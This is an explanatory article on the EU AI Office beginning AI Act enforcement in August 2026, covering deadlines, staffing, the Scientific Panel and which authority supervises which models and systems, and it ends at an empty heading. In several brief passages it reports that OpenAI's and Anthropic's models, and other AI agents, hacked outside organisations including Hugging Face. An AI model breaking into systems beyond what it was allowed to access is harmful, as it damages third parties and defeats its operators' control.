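# The European Union's AI enforcement team in Brussels

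## What was announced on 31 July 2026 and the law behind it

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union (EU), that supervises developers of general-purpose AI models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It also supervises some products that run on those models. Its powers come from the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which applies in stages between February 2025 and August 2028. On 31 July 2026 the Commission announced that the office would begin enforcing the Act on 2 August. The Associated Press reported the same day that the EU had rolled out a new team to rein in AI companies across the world.

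### The press release and the news story

The European Commission's press release, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), covers two changes that took effect on 2 August. From that day, the AI Office could enforce the rules for companies that develop general-purpose models. These companies must document certain information about their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm. The Commission's examples include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights, loss of human control over AI, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials.

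The other change was a set of new transparency rules. Chatbots must tell users they are dealing with AI, deepfakes must carry a label, and AI-generated content must carry a mark that software can detect. The Commission published a first list of more than 180 organisations that had signed a voluntary code on how to do this.

According to the release, the AI Office shares enforcement of the transparency rules and the Act's outright bans with national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions. Sixty independent experts advise the office, which has opened online channels for complaints and whistleblowers. The Commission also reminded member states that effective enforcement depends on them naming national authorities and giving those authorities adequate resources. The release announces one appointment, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro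 Abate as the office's Lead Scientific Adviser, but does not mention 38 additional people or any other expansion of the staff.

Sam McNeil's AP story, which ABC News published as *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), focused on the new staff. McNeil wrote that the EU was adding 38 people to the AI Office, who would begin monitoring companies from new firms to American and Chinese giants "like OpenAI and DeepSeek". Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, said enforcement was a step towards "AI that people and businesses can understand and trust". As background, the story described the EU's wish to depend less on Washington and Beijing, and recent disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had hacked other organisations. Fortune published the same text under the title *Brussels responds to explosion of AI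 risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026), and its full headline called the staff "a new team of 38 bureaucrats".

That headline describes jobs the EU had not yet funded. The day before, Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the Commission had proposed 38 extra employees for the office, but that the posts still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026), from the Cypriot outlet Politis, similarly reported that about 40 positions were expected during 2027, in two existing units of a "two-year-old" office. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), published on 28 July, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. The "new team" was therefore a planned expansion of an office dating from 2024, and existing staff took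 on the work that began on 2 August.

AP also wrote that the AI Act "comes into force on Sunday". It had been in force since 1 August 2024, according to *Safer and more transparent AI*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The mistake is easy to make because an EU regulation can have several starting dates. It enters into force when it becomes law, but its duties may apply from later dates written into it, and the power to punish breaches may start later still. For general-purpose models, the three dates are 1 August 2024, 2 August 2025 and 2 August 2026. A company that released a new model in the autumn of 2025 and ignored its duties was therefore already breaking the law, though the Commission could not yet fine it.

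The European Commission presents that gap as deliberate in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, an answer on its help pages. Developers of the most advanced models had to comply for one year before the enforcement powers took effect. For instance, they had to notify the Commission when they knew they were developing such a model, and to assess and mitigate its systemic risks.

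AP described a "Compliance Tool" that tech users can use to alert the authorities, but the Commission calls it the Complaint Tool. *Implementation of European artificial intelligence legislation and new transparency requirements to begin*, in the Brussels news bulletin Agence Europe, also calls it a complaints tool. People use it to report someone else's alleged breach, not to check their own company's compliance.

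Sources also differ on the date. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers before the AI Office, refers to a "30 July press release" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The evidence favours 31 July. Agence Europe dates the announcement to Friday 31 July, and the law firm Sorainen (2026) lists the release under the same date. The release also states that the Commission published the list of signatories "today", and Agence Europe dates that list to 31 July. The earlier date may come from a briefing, since Politis mentions a Commission official who spoke to journalists on Thursday 30 July.

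### Models, systems and the companies behind them

The AI Act separates models from systems. A model is the trained core, which can do little for a user on its own, and a system is the product around it, such as a chatbot or an image generator. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines an AI system as a "machine-based system" that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. ChatGPT is a system in this sense, built on the GPT models. The distinction matters because the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models but shares supervision of systems with national authorities.

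A general-purpose AI model can perform many different tasks, and other companies can build it into many different products. A model that only reads X-rays would not qualify. Some general-purpose models are so capable that their failure or misuse could cause large-scale harm. The Act's term for these is "models with systemic risk", and their developers have safety duties in addition to the paperwork that every developer of a general-purpose model must complete.

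The law then sorts companies by what they do with the technology. Germany's federal regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, reproduces the two most important definitions. A provider develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name or trademark, "whether for payment or free of charge". A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional activity.

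If a newspaper illustrates an article with an AI-made picture, the newspaper is the deployer and the company that sells the image generator is the provider. A reader who makes a picture at home for fun is neither. If the image company built its product on another firm's general-purpose model, it is a downstream provider and can expect documentation from that model's developer. Most of these duties start when a company places the model or system on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. They can apply to companies based outside the EU, which is why a story about Brussels officials could name OpenAI and DeepSeek.

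Prohibited practices are uses of AI that the EU bans outright, in Article 5 of the Act. The Commission's examples are systems that manipulate people, exploit their vulnerabilities in harmful ways or unfairly score them. These practices carry the Act's heaviest fines, which Politis gives as up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, compared with €15 million or 3% for other breaches. High-risk systems are legal but must meet strict requirements. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) lists uses in education, biometrics and migration as high-risk, along with AI inside physical products.

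### A timetable that changed a week before

The high-risk rules were meant to be the most important rules taking effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU had just postponed them through the AI Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025 as part of a wider package on digital rules, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council took its decision on 29 June. The presidents of both institutions signed the text on 8 July, and the EU's Official Journal published it on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original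 rules would have started to apply. The lawmakers cited this deadline as their reason for bringing the Omnibus into force "as a matter of urgency", on the third day after publication.

The EU postponed the high-risk rules because companies were still waiting for the technical standards they would use to show compliance, and some member states had not yet set up their authorities. Rules for high-risk systems in areas such as education moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and rules for AI inside regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The Commission had originally wanted the rules to start some months after it declared the supporting measures ready, with those same dates as the latest possible start. The Parliament and the Council instead wrote fixed dates into the law, which makes it easier for companies to plan but means the rules will not automatically start earlier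 if the standards are ready sooner.

The Omnibus strengthened some parts of the law and softened others. It added two bans to Article 5, on AI systems that generate intimate images of real people without their consent and on those that generate child sexual abuse material. It also put more AI systems under the AI Office. Providers of generative systems already on the market got a grace period for adding machine-readable marks, which ended on 2 December 2026, two months earlier than the Commission had proposed. Among the softened duties, for example, companies must now support the AI literacy of their staff but don't have to guarantee a particular level. The Omnibus did not change the start date for enforcement against the developers of general-purpose models.

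The main dates, including these changes, are below. Most come from Article 113 of the Act, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, and from the text of the Omnibus.

- 1 August 2024: the AI Act enters into force.
- 2 February 2025: the original list of prohibited practices starts to apply.
- 2 August 2025: the duties of general-purpose model providers start to apply to new models, as do most of the Act's provisions on penalties.
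- 2 August 2026: the transparency rules start to apply, and the Commission gains its enforcement powers over model providers.
- 2 December 2026: the bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material start to apply. The grace period for machine-readable marks ends.
- 2 August 2027: providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply.
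- 2 December 2027: the rules for high-risk systems in listed areas, such as education and migration, start to apply.
- 2 August 2028: the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products start to apply.

August 2026 is prominent in this list partly because Article 113 makes 2 August 2026 the default start date for any provision without a date of its own. The chapter on penalties applied from August 2025, except for Article 101, which covers fines for providers of general-purpose models. Article 101 had no date of its own, so the Commission's power to fine those providers began on 2 August 2026.

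The August 2027 date comes from Article 111(3) of the Act, which gives older models two extra years. Few outlets mention it. *EU AI Act Transparency Rules for ChatGPT and Gemini Take Effect*, on the news aggregator Particle.news, is an exception. It dates the office's power to fine from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for existing ones. As new models are released, the extension covers a smaller share of those in use, since a model that first reached the EU market in 2026 gets no extra time.

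### Three targets in three parts of the law

Deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking fall under separate articles of the law, which bind different people and started to apply on different dates. The AP headline listed all three as if one set of rules covered them from the same Sunday.

| Target in the headline | Part of the AI Act | What it requires | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | Article 50, transparency | Deployers label deepfakes; providers build machine-readable marks into AI-generated content | 2 August 2026; for marks in systems already on the market, 2 December 2026 |
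| Illicit imagery | Article 5, prohibited practices | No marketing or use of AI systems to make intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material; for general-purpose tools, reasonable safeguards | 2 December 2026 |
| Hacking | Article 55, models with systemic risk | Developers assess and reduce the risk that their models enable or carry out cyberattacks | Duties 2 August 2025; enforcement 2 August 2026 |

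Deepfakes remain legal under the AI Act, but Article 50 requires disclosure. A properly labelled deepfake complies with that article even if the person it shows objects. Other laws, such as those on defamation or fraud, may still apply.

AP's McNeil prematurely listed "the publishing of sexually explicit material" among the violations Brussels aimed to track. No specific AI Act rule on sexual imagery applied on 2 August, and none would for another four months. The new bans apply to companies that market an AI system built to make the forbidden material, or one that foreseeably makes it and lacks adequate safeguards, and to deployers who use a system to make it. They do not cover publishing as such, or explicit images of adults who have consented.

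The duties on hacking, by contrast, were older than the coverage suggested. Developers of models with systemic risk had been required to address cyber risks since August 2025. When OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an American AI development platform, the Commission was days away from being able to fine developers for neglecting those risks.

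## Who works in the AI Office and who advises it

The officials who began enforcing the AI Act on 2 August are ordinary Commission staff. They work in the AI Office, which is a directorate of DG CONNECT, the Commission's digital policy department, rather than an independent agency. DG CONNECT reports to Henna Virkkunen. The office's staff investigate companies and prepare decisions, while the Commission itself formally demands information and imposes fines.

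Euronews (2024) reported that the Commission set up the AI Office in May 2024 by restructuring an existing AI unit. Lucilla Sioli, until then the Commission's director for AI and digital industry, became the office's first head.

### The units that enforce the law

The office has six units, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*. Four mainly promote AI in Europe, covering AI and robotics research, innovation and policy coordination, AI for societal good, and health and life sciences. The other two enforce the AI Act. Regulation and Compliance handles the legal side, and AI Safety examines how developers of the most advanced models manage risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

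At the end of July 2026, a Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 staff, with 34 in Regulation and Compliance and 38 in AI Safety. These two enforcement units make up about half of the office, and their staff also have other duties, such as drafting guidelines and codes of practice. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that has urged the office to use its powers early, told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement.

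### How the staff numbers fit together

Published figures for the office differ mainly because they come from different months. In order, they show slow growth:

- May 2024: the Commission planned an office of 140 people and still had to recruit about 80 of them, according to Euronews.
- Around December 2024: the office had about 85 staff, of whom about 30 worked on implementing the AI Act, according to the German MEP Axel Voss.
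- Mid-2025: it had more than 100 experts, according to data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office*.
- Autumn 2025: it had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.
- June 2026: it had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in AI Safety. Virkkunen gave these figures in a parliamentary reply, as reported by Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.
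- 30 July 2026: it had 145 staff, according to Soares.

The office took about two years to reach the size the Commission had originally planned. It also fell short of the 160 staff its hiring plan implied for the end of 2025.

A later figure of about 165 staff doesn't fit the earlier counts. *The Enforcement Desk* (Nair, 2026) gave this figure in August, after the Commission had advertised about 40 contract jobs. The article appeared on Forkast, a news site that seems to be machine-written. The figure looks like the old count of 125 plus the 40 advertised jobs, but those jobs were still unfilled and the office had grown since that count. If the office filled all the jobs and nobody left, it would grow from 145 to about 185 people.

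Counts of the AI Safety unit's staff also vary, but only slightly. Soares reported 38 people, two days after The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026) reported 36. Politis counted 71 people in the two enforcement units together, one fewer than Soares. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026) says that in late September the New York Times put the AI Safety unit at about 40. Rounding, staff turnover or vacant posts could explain such small differences.

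### The 38 extra jobs

The number 38 comes from the budget estimate that the Commission attached to its AI Omnibus proposal in November 2025. The Commission expected the Omnibus to give the office many more AI systems to supervise, and calculated that the new tasks would need 53 full-time staff. It could move only 15 people from other work because its staff were already fully occupied, so it needed 38 more.

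Earlier that month, *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) had reported that the office planned to hire 53 people. The published estimate also gives a total of 53, which includes the 15 people who already worked there.

None of the 38 was in post on 31 July 2026. The Commission was still inviting applications through its *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), with a deadline of 8 September. It reserved the right to postpone or stop recruitment, depending on the 2027 budget and the EU's long-term budget for 2028 to 2034. The Commission may have hoped to hire sooner, because its 2025 estimate included six months of staff costs for the new tasks in 2026.

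The call describes four kinds of job:

- Technology specialists develop tests for AI models, run them and help investigate possible breaches.
- Legal officers investigate possible breaches and advise on the law.
- Operations specialists keep track of each company under supervision, including its correspondence and missed deadlines.
- Paralegals organise evidence and manage case files.

For the technical jobs, the Commission wants people who can red-team models, which means attacking them to find their weaknesses, and people who can protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. It also wants specialists in AI chips, social scientists who run experiments, and forecasters.

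The Commission justified the posts with a 2025 estimate that it would need 53 staff to supervise AI systems, such as a chatbot whose provider also developed the underlying model. The duties in the 2026 call also include testing the models themselves, so the recruits may spend part of their time on work that the estimate did not cover.

### Why hiring has been slow

Pay is an obstacle to recruitment. Transformer found that the office's job postings in 2025 offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, and EU staff pay little tax. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who worked on the AI Act, said these would be good salaries in almost any other sector but could not compete with those in AI. Technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars a year. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, said the Commission's rigid pay scales leave it little room to improve an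 offer.

Costs in the 2025 budget estimate are similar. It sets aside €4.858 million in 2027 for 48 contract staff and seconded national experts, including the 38 additional people and 10 moved from other work. This is about €101,000 per person, including whatever the Commission pays on top of salaries.

Commission staff must also be EU citizens, which excludes British and American researchers unless they hold an EU passport. Baneth also described an unwritten political wish for a balance of nationalities. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, told Transformer that Europe's pool of AI talent is very small. Many European AI experts move to the United States for higher pay or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

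The hiring procedure takes several months. Under the 2026 call, candidates must register in a database run by the EU's personnel selection office and separately express interest in the AI Office. When a job becomes vacant, the Commission searches for the best matches and may invite them to a multiple-choice test, an interview or both. Passing the test does not guarantee an offer. A successful candidate gets a one-year contract, which the Commission can extend to a total of six years.

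Some candidates took other jobs while they waited, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk and helps fund Transformer's publisher. A one-year contract also seems unattractive to someone with a permanent job, though no one Transformer interviewed mentioned this.

Senior posts stayed empty even longer. In June 2024, the office still lacked a head of AI Safety and a chief scientific adviser, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024). Matthieu Delescluse, who has two decades of experience in digital policy, took over AI Safety only in December 2025 (Bertuzzi, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, 2025). Applications for the adviser post closed in December 2024, but the Commission did not announce an appointment until July 2026.

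The office attracted some people with strong technical backgrounds. The first employee of its AI Safety unit was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the research organisation RAND. Transformer reported that later recruits included Simon Möller, previously at Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who had worked for the British government's AI Security Institute. At least two members of the office left for the British institute in 2025.

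### The comparison with the United Kingdom

Critics often compare the office with the AI Security Institute, a British government body founded in 2023 to study the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. The institute had about 250 staff in August 2025, around 90 of them technical, according to Transformer. The AI Office had more than 125 staff that autumn, including those who work on research funding and health.

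The British institute started with £100 million ($135 million), while the Center for Future Generations, a think tank, puts the AI Office's funding at €46.5 million ($55 million). The British figure is initial funding, so the two sums may not cover the same period.

The institute had advantages in recruitment. It could pay more than normal civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. Its founders also freed it from much of the usual government bureaucracy.

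The UK, however, has no equivalent of the AI Act for the institute to enforce, so its staff can concentrate on studying models. The AI Office also has to write guidance, handle complaints and build cases that can survive a court challenge. The institute shows that a European government could assemble a large technical team quickly, but not how many people an enforcer needs.

### Whether the office is too small

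Voss argued around the end of 2024 that the office needed more than 200 people working on the AI rules. He compared the roughly 30 people doing that work at the time with more than 150 at the British institute. In May 2026 he and four other MEPs wrote to the Commission that the office's resources did "not appear aligned with the scale and complexity" of its tasks, The Next Web reported. By October, after a series of incidents in which AI agents hacked other organisations, Voss said enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted, according to Uuk.

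According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), the think tank Pour Demain recommended that the office have at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. Christoph agreed that the office had too few people for its mandate and added that the Omnibus would increase its workload.

The office had 72 people in its enforcement units at the end of July, well below both figures. Filling all 38 new posts would bring those units to about 110. Because of the shortage, Touzet told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies that develop the most capable models. This would make better use of a small staff but leave less time for other companies and for the AI systems that the Omnibus added.

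The European Commission maintains in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that the office is ready and that it has "established the structures and competencies needed" to use its powers. Virkkunen made a similar case in her parliamentary reply, saying that most of the AI Safety staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, and that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also supported the department.

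The Commission's own budget estimate partly supports the critics, though. It described existing staff as sufficient only for the supervision the office already carried out. The Omnibus widened that supervision in July 2026, before the EU had agreed the money for more staff. The postponement of the high-risk rules gives the office some relief, but it already has to supervise some AI systems under the transparency rules and the bans.

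Before August, the AI Office was limited by its legal powers as well as its size. The Next Web reported that the office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get access to some advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos. The office had no legal right to that access until 2 August.

### The Scientific Panel

The Commission also relies on outside experts. In June 2026 it appointed two advisory bodies, which it introduced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The larger one, the Advisory Forum, has 174 members chosen from more than 700 applicants, according to Politecnico di Milano's *Nicola Gatti appointed to the AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026). The members come from industry, academia and civil society, and advise on general questions such as technical standards.

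The Scientific Panel has a more direct part in enforcement. Its 60 independent experts advise the AI Office on general-purpose models, including how to test them and which ones pose systemic risks. National authorities can ask for the panel's help, but the AI Office decides whether each request is justified. The Commission can also appoint individual members to test a model on its behalf.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the rules for the panel and caps its membership at 60. The European Commission (2025) invited applications for all 60 places. Members serve for two years and can be reappointed. Each EU country should have one to three members, as should Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, if suitable people apply. At least four-fifths of the members must come from those countries. When candidates are equally qualified, the Commission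 must prefer those of the under-represented gender.

Up to 12 members can therefore come from elsewhere, which gives the office access to people it could not employ. The European Commission lists 11 such members, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the American policy researcher Miles Brundage. Most of the panel work at universities. Their fields include testing what models can do, cyberattacks, the security of AI companies and the measurement of computing power. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland as chair and Nicolas Moës of Belgium as vice-chair. Under the regulation, the panel recommends candidates by simple majority and the Commission appoints them.

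#### What the panel can set in motion

The panel's strongest tool is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office about a possible systemic risk. Members can prepare one on their own initiative, but a simple majority of the whole panel must support it, which means 31 votes when all 60 seats are filled. The panel may adopt a "silence procedure" for its votes, under which members who raise no objection count as agreeing. This could make it much easier to reach a majority in a group of busy academics spread across many countries.

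The panel can also propose that the Commission demand documents or information from a model provider. One third of the members, or 20 people, must support the proposal. The rapporteur, the member appointed to lead a particular task, must make the proposal and show that the task is impossible without the information. If the company hands it over, only the rapporteur and the members working on that task may see it.

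| Step | Support needed with 60 members | What the AI Office can do |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified alert | 31 | Take enforcement measures or close the alert |
| Proposed information request | 20 | Prepare a request for the Commission to issue, or refuse and give reasons |

The AI Office has two weeks to respond in both cases, but the period starts only once it considers the file complete, and it can ask for more details first. Before acting on an alert, it must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states. Under the regulation, the office must explain why it has refused an information request, but it has no similar duty when it closes an alert. The panel can therefore formally alert the office to a risk but cannot force it to investigate.

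The scientific panel and the AI Office have also worked together informally. In autumn 2026 the panel contributed questions to the office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

#### Independence

Panel members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare relevant interests, including those of close family members, and update the declarations when their circumstances change. The regulation requires the Commission to publish these declarations along with members' names and CVs. A member who breaks the rules can lose their seat.

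The panel is less independent of the Commission. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, jointly run its secretariat. The Commission also chooses who works on each task. Members are paid for leading or contributing to tasks the AI Office has requested, so drafting an alert on their own initiative would normally be unpaid. This gives the Commission considerable influence over how members spend their time, though it doesn't prevent them from criticising the office.

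### The Lead Scientific Adviser

Alessandro Abate, whose appointment the Commission announced on 31 July, is a professor of verification and control at Oxford. Verification means checking, often with mathematical proof, that a system behaves as its designers specified. Abate applies it to systems whose behaviour involves chance, including autonomous machines and AI, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*.

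The adviser works inside the AI Office and leads its scientific approach to general-purpose models. The job advertisement, which Euronews (2025) quoted before the post was filled, emphasized testing and evaluating models in close collaboration with the AI Safety unit. The European Commission also includes support for innovation and the adoption of AI in Abate's role.

Abate is also on the Commission's list of Scientific Panel members, updated on 5 November 2026. If that list is accurate, one of the 60 outside experts also advises the office from within. The panel's independence rules do not specifically forbid this, since they restrict ties to AI providers rather than to the Commission.

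## Which companies and products the AI Office can act against

The AI Office supervises every general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever its developer is based. Its authority over AI systems, the products that run on those models, is narrower and depends on who made the system and where people use it. Two chatbots that look alike can therefore have different supervisors.

### How the law divides the work

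The division rests mainly on Article 75 of the AI Act, which the AI Omnibus rewrote in July 2026. Under the new text on EUR-Lex, the EU's online database of laws, these questions identify the responsible authority:

1. Does the problem lie in a general-purpose model itself? The AI Office is responsible, because the Commission has exclusive power over model providers.
2. Does an EU institution or agency market or use the system? The European Data Protection Supervisor is responsible. An example would be a chatbot that the European Parliament runs for its staff.
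3. Is the system a very large online platform or search engine, or part of one? The AI Office is responsible. These are services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the Commission has designated under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms.
4. Did the same company, or companies in the same group, make both the system and the model under it? The AI Office is responsible, with some exceptions.
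5. Does none of this apply? A national authority is responsible.

The third and fourth answers cover providers. National authorities still supervise deployers, such as a newspaper that publishes AI-made pictures, unless the deployer belongs to the same corporate group as the provider.

The original Article 75 gave the AI Office powers over a system only if the same provider had made both the system and its model, and it did not explicitly make those powers exclusive. On a strict reading, a company could have avoided the office by putting its model and its chatbot in separate subsidiaries. The Omnibus closed that gap, added platforms and search engines, and made the office's authority exclusive.

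It also removed some systems from the office's authority. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, the office "will no longer be responsible" for systems used in the administration of justice, by police and border authorities, or by financial institutions. The same applies to AI in products with their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. EUR-Lex also lists critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply. The lawmakers wanted to leave these fields to the specialists who already supervise them. If OpenAI built a diagnostic device on its own model, for instance, a national authority would supervise the device and the AI Office would supervise the model.

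### When a model counts as general-purpose or as a systemic risk

The Act defines a general-purpose model by the range of tasks it can perform. That leaves plenty of room for argument, so the Commission added a rough numerical test in its July 2025 guidelines. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations, such as single multiplications, and it can generate text, speech, images or video. A chess program would fail the test however much computing power went into it, because it can only play chess.

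For systemic risk, the question is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that they do once training has taken more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the lower figure. Developers can estimate the total with a common rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or fragments of words it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold, but doubling the tokens to 20 trillion raises the total to about 1.2 × 10^25, which is above it. The legal total also includes operations used later to improve the model before release, such as those for fine-tuning.

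Whether a model has crossed the threshold depends on its active parameters and the amount of training data. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only that fraction belongs in the formula. The Next Web reported that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, but that total isn't enough to tell whether the model crossed the threshold.

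A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception that poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the Scientific Panel. In deciding whether to do so, it considers factors such as the model's test performance, data and number of users.

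Computing power is an imperfect measure of danger. Its advantage is that developers can calculate it before training ends, when there is not yet a finished model to test. But as training methods improve, developers can get the same abilities from fewer operations, so a dangerous model may stay under the limit. Such a model can still be designated if the AI Office or the panel notices it.

### What every model provider must do

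Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm that advises technology companies, lists four things that every provider of a general-purpose model should have ready:

- Technical documentation describes how the provider built and tested the model. The AI Office can ask to see it, but the provider does not have to publish it.
- Information for downstream providers explains what the model can and cannot do, so that companies building on it can meet their own duties.
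- A copyright policy sets out how the provider complies with EU copyright law. In particular, it must respect the wishes of rights holders who have opted out of having their work mined for data.
- A public summary describes the content used for training, following a template from the Commission.

According to the Act's preamble, the copyright duty applies to any provider on the EU market, wherever the model was trained. An American company that trains a model in Texas, under American copyright law, still needs a copyright policy that meets EU requirements if it wants to offer the model in Europe.

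Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its parameters are exempt from the first two items, but they still need the copyright policy and the public summary. The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk, and all providers of such models have further duties on safety and security.

A company that adapts someone else's model does not usually take on these duties for the whole model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, it becomes a model provider itself if adapting the model takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Few firms that fine-tune a large model for their own product use nearly that much.

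### Four cases

#### An image made in ChatGPT

OpenAI developed both ChatGPT and the models behind it, so the AI Office supervises both. If ChatGPT fails to put the required machine-readable mark in an image, the AI Office handles the case. The same image can lead to a second case before a national authority. If the image is a deepfake of a politician and a newspaper publishes it without a label, the newspaper's national authority is responsible, because the newspaper is a deployer outside OpenAI's group.

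OpenAI has a second supervisor inside the Commission. The Commission announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* that it had designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. The decision came on 31 August 2026 and brought the number of designated services to 28, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, which include risk assessments and independent audits. Vermeulen and Lemoine write in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) that these duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU.

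The designation changes little about who enforces the AI Act against ChatGPT, since the AI Office was already responsible, but it makes coordination harder. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank Interface, whose analysis Uuk summarises, sees the DSA as the main law for risks from ChatGPT's design and use, such as risks to elections and minors. The AI Act is still necessary because the DSA does not regulate how companies train models. Böswald wants the two Commission teams to connect their risk assessments. The Omnibus allows them to exchange views, but under its preamble, they need the company's agreement to use information obtained under one law to enforce the other. OpenAI could therefore considerably slow a joint investigation by refusing.

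#### A chatbot built into X

Grok, the chatbot in X, comes from xAI, which belongs to the same group as the platform. The AI Office is responsible for Grok because the group made both the model and the chatbot, and also because X is a designated very large platform.

The second ground would matter if X replaced Grok with a chatbot that a small firm had built on another company's model. Under the original Article 75, a national authority would have supervised that chatbot. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office would supervise it because it would be part of X.

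For AI inside a platform, the lawmakers want the Commission to start with the risk assessments and audits the DSA already requires. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act. The Commission already supervises X under the DSA, and Christoph notes that it opened formal proceedings against X within months of those rules taking effect in August 2023.

#### An undressing app built on someone else's open model

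If a small firm adapts an open image model to remove clothes from photographs and sells the result as an app, a national authority is responsible for enforcement, not the AI Office, because the firm provides the app but did not make the original model. Selling the app through a large app store would probably not change this, since the app would not be part of the store in the way that Grok is part of X.

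The AI Office can still check whether the model's developer has met its duties for the model, such as publishing a training summary. But the new ban on undressing apps applies to AI systems, so a developer that published only the model would not normally be answerable for the app under that ban. A developer that released a complete image generator could be. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) expects providers to correct known misuse, but takes into account how they distributed the system, including through open-source releases. A company can change a website it runs far more easily than a file thousands of people have already copied.

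#### A model offered from China without an EU office

The AI Office is responsible for a Chinese AI model offered in the EU, just as it would be for a French one. If a European firm builds a chatbot on the model, a national authority supervises the chatbot. The Chinese developer must appoint a representative in the EU before offering the model there, unless the model is open-source and poses no systemic risk. A developer that fails to appoint a required representative is in breach from its first day on the market, though the AI Office may have trouble enforcing the rule.

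### How the law reaches companies abroad

Under Article 2, the AI Act applies to anyone who places a model or system on the EU market, "irrespective of" where the company is established. EU product law generally works this way. A foreign carmaker, for example, must meet European safety rules to sell cars in Europe, wherever its factories are. A company can place a model on the market by selling access to it online or by offering it as a free download. Article 2 also exempts systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the article with the latest changes.

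The authorised representative gives the AI Office a contact in the EU. It can be a person or a company, and it must check that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation, keep a copy for ten years and answer the office's questions. If the provider breaches its duties, the representative must resign and tell the office why. The Act also requires foreign providers of high-risk systems to appoint a representative, but not the makers of ordinary apps, so a foreign undressing app could be sold across Europe without a representative in the EU.

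#### If a company ignores Brussels

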